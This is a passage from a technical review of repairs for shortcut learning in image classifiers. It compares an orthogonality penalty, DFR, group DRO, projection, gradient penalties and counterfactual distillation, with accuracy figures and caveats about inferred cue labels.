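The orthogonality penalty had the highest accuracy on all four tasks, though it beat plain fine-tuning by less than a point on three of them. Kamalaruban and colleagues also report that the penalty consistently reduced the differences between men and women, that adversarial training improved some measures in some cases, and that subtraction had no clear benefit.

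This is better evidence for orthogonality than the experiments with whole weight vectors, probably because the forbidden directions came from a network trained to detect the attribute. But like GRASP, the method constrains only the update, so it would not remove a reliance on gender that the starting network already had. The experiments started from an ImageNet network that had never learned these tasks, so they tested whether the penalty prevents a new reliance on gender.

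### A comparison of five repairs

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five repair methods on the same trained classifiers. Most of its nine test cases had only 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each minority group. The cues included background brightness, watermark opacity, gender, and the colour cast of microscope images from different hospitals.

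Two of the repairs were DFR and group DRO. A third, P-ClArC, projects out a cue direction as described above. RR-ClArC instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how strongly the score responds to that direction:

λ·(∇_a score · v)²

where a is the vector of internal values at the chosen layer.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses an image generator to edit each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the object's true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has probably altered only the cue, and the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data served as the teacher in place of a human expert.

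The table shows averages over the nine cases. Average group accuracy gives each group equal weight.

| Method | Information about the cue | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | none | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | group labels | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | group labels | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection | group labels | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Gradient penalty | group labels | 78.9% | 60.5% |
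| Counterfactual distillation | a teacher's judgements | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual distillation had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, the gradient penalty in two and DFR in one. Among the methods based on explaining the classifier's decisions, only projection improved average group accuracy in every case, and its fine-tuning took just a minute or two.

Counterfactual distillation retrained only the last layer, so the ranking is weaker evidence for changing the backbone than it seems. Its advantage came from new images, while DFR had to reuse training images, and in most cases had only 32 of them. The classifier usually got all of these right already, which left almost no loss to learn from. On a set of ovarian follicle images, where DFR had 93 images per group, it raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the 83.9% that counterfactual distillation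 reached. All the networks also started from random weights, so their features were probably weaker than those of an ImageNet-pretrained network.

Projection and the gradient penalty did better on average than DFR with the same few minority images. As with muting, estimating a cue direction seems to need less data than fitting a new last layer. Choosing where to apply that direction was harder. In one CelebA case, projection after the first layer did best on the validation images, but projection after the sixth would have done best on the test images.

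These methods also depend on accurate labels. In the study, inferring the cue labels by grouping saliency maps with similar patterns worked reliably only for background brightness. In one watermark case, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group had the correct cue label, and the gradient penalty's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% with true labels to 57.0% with inferred labels. For gender, the grouping gave no usable labels. Counterfactual distillation doesn't need cue labels, but a human teacher would have to make about 4,000 judgements for a dataset of 1,000 images with four edited versions of each.
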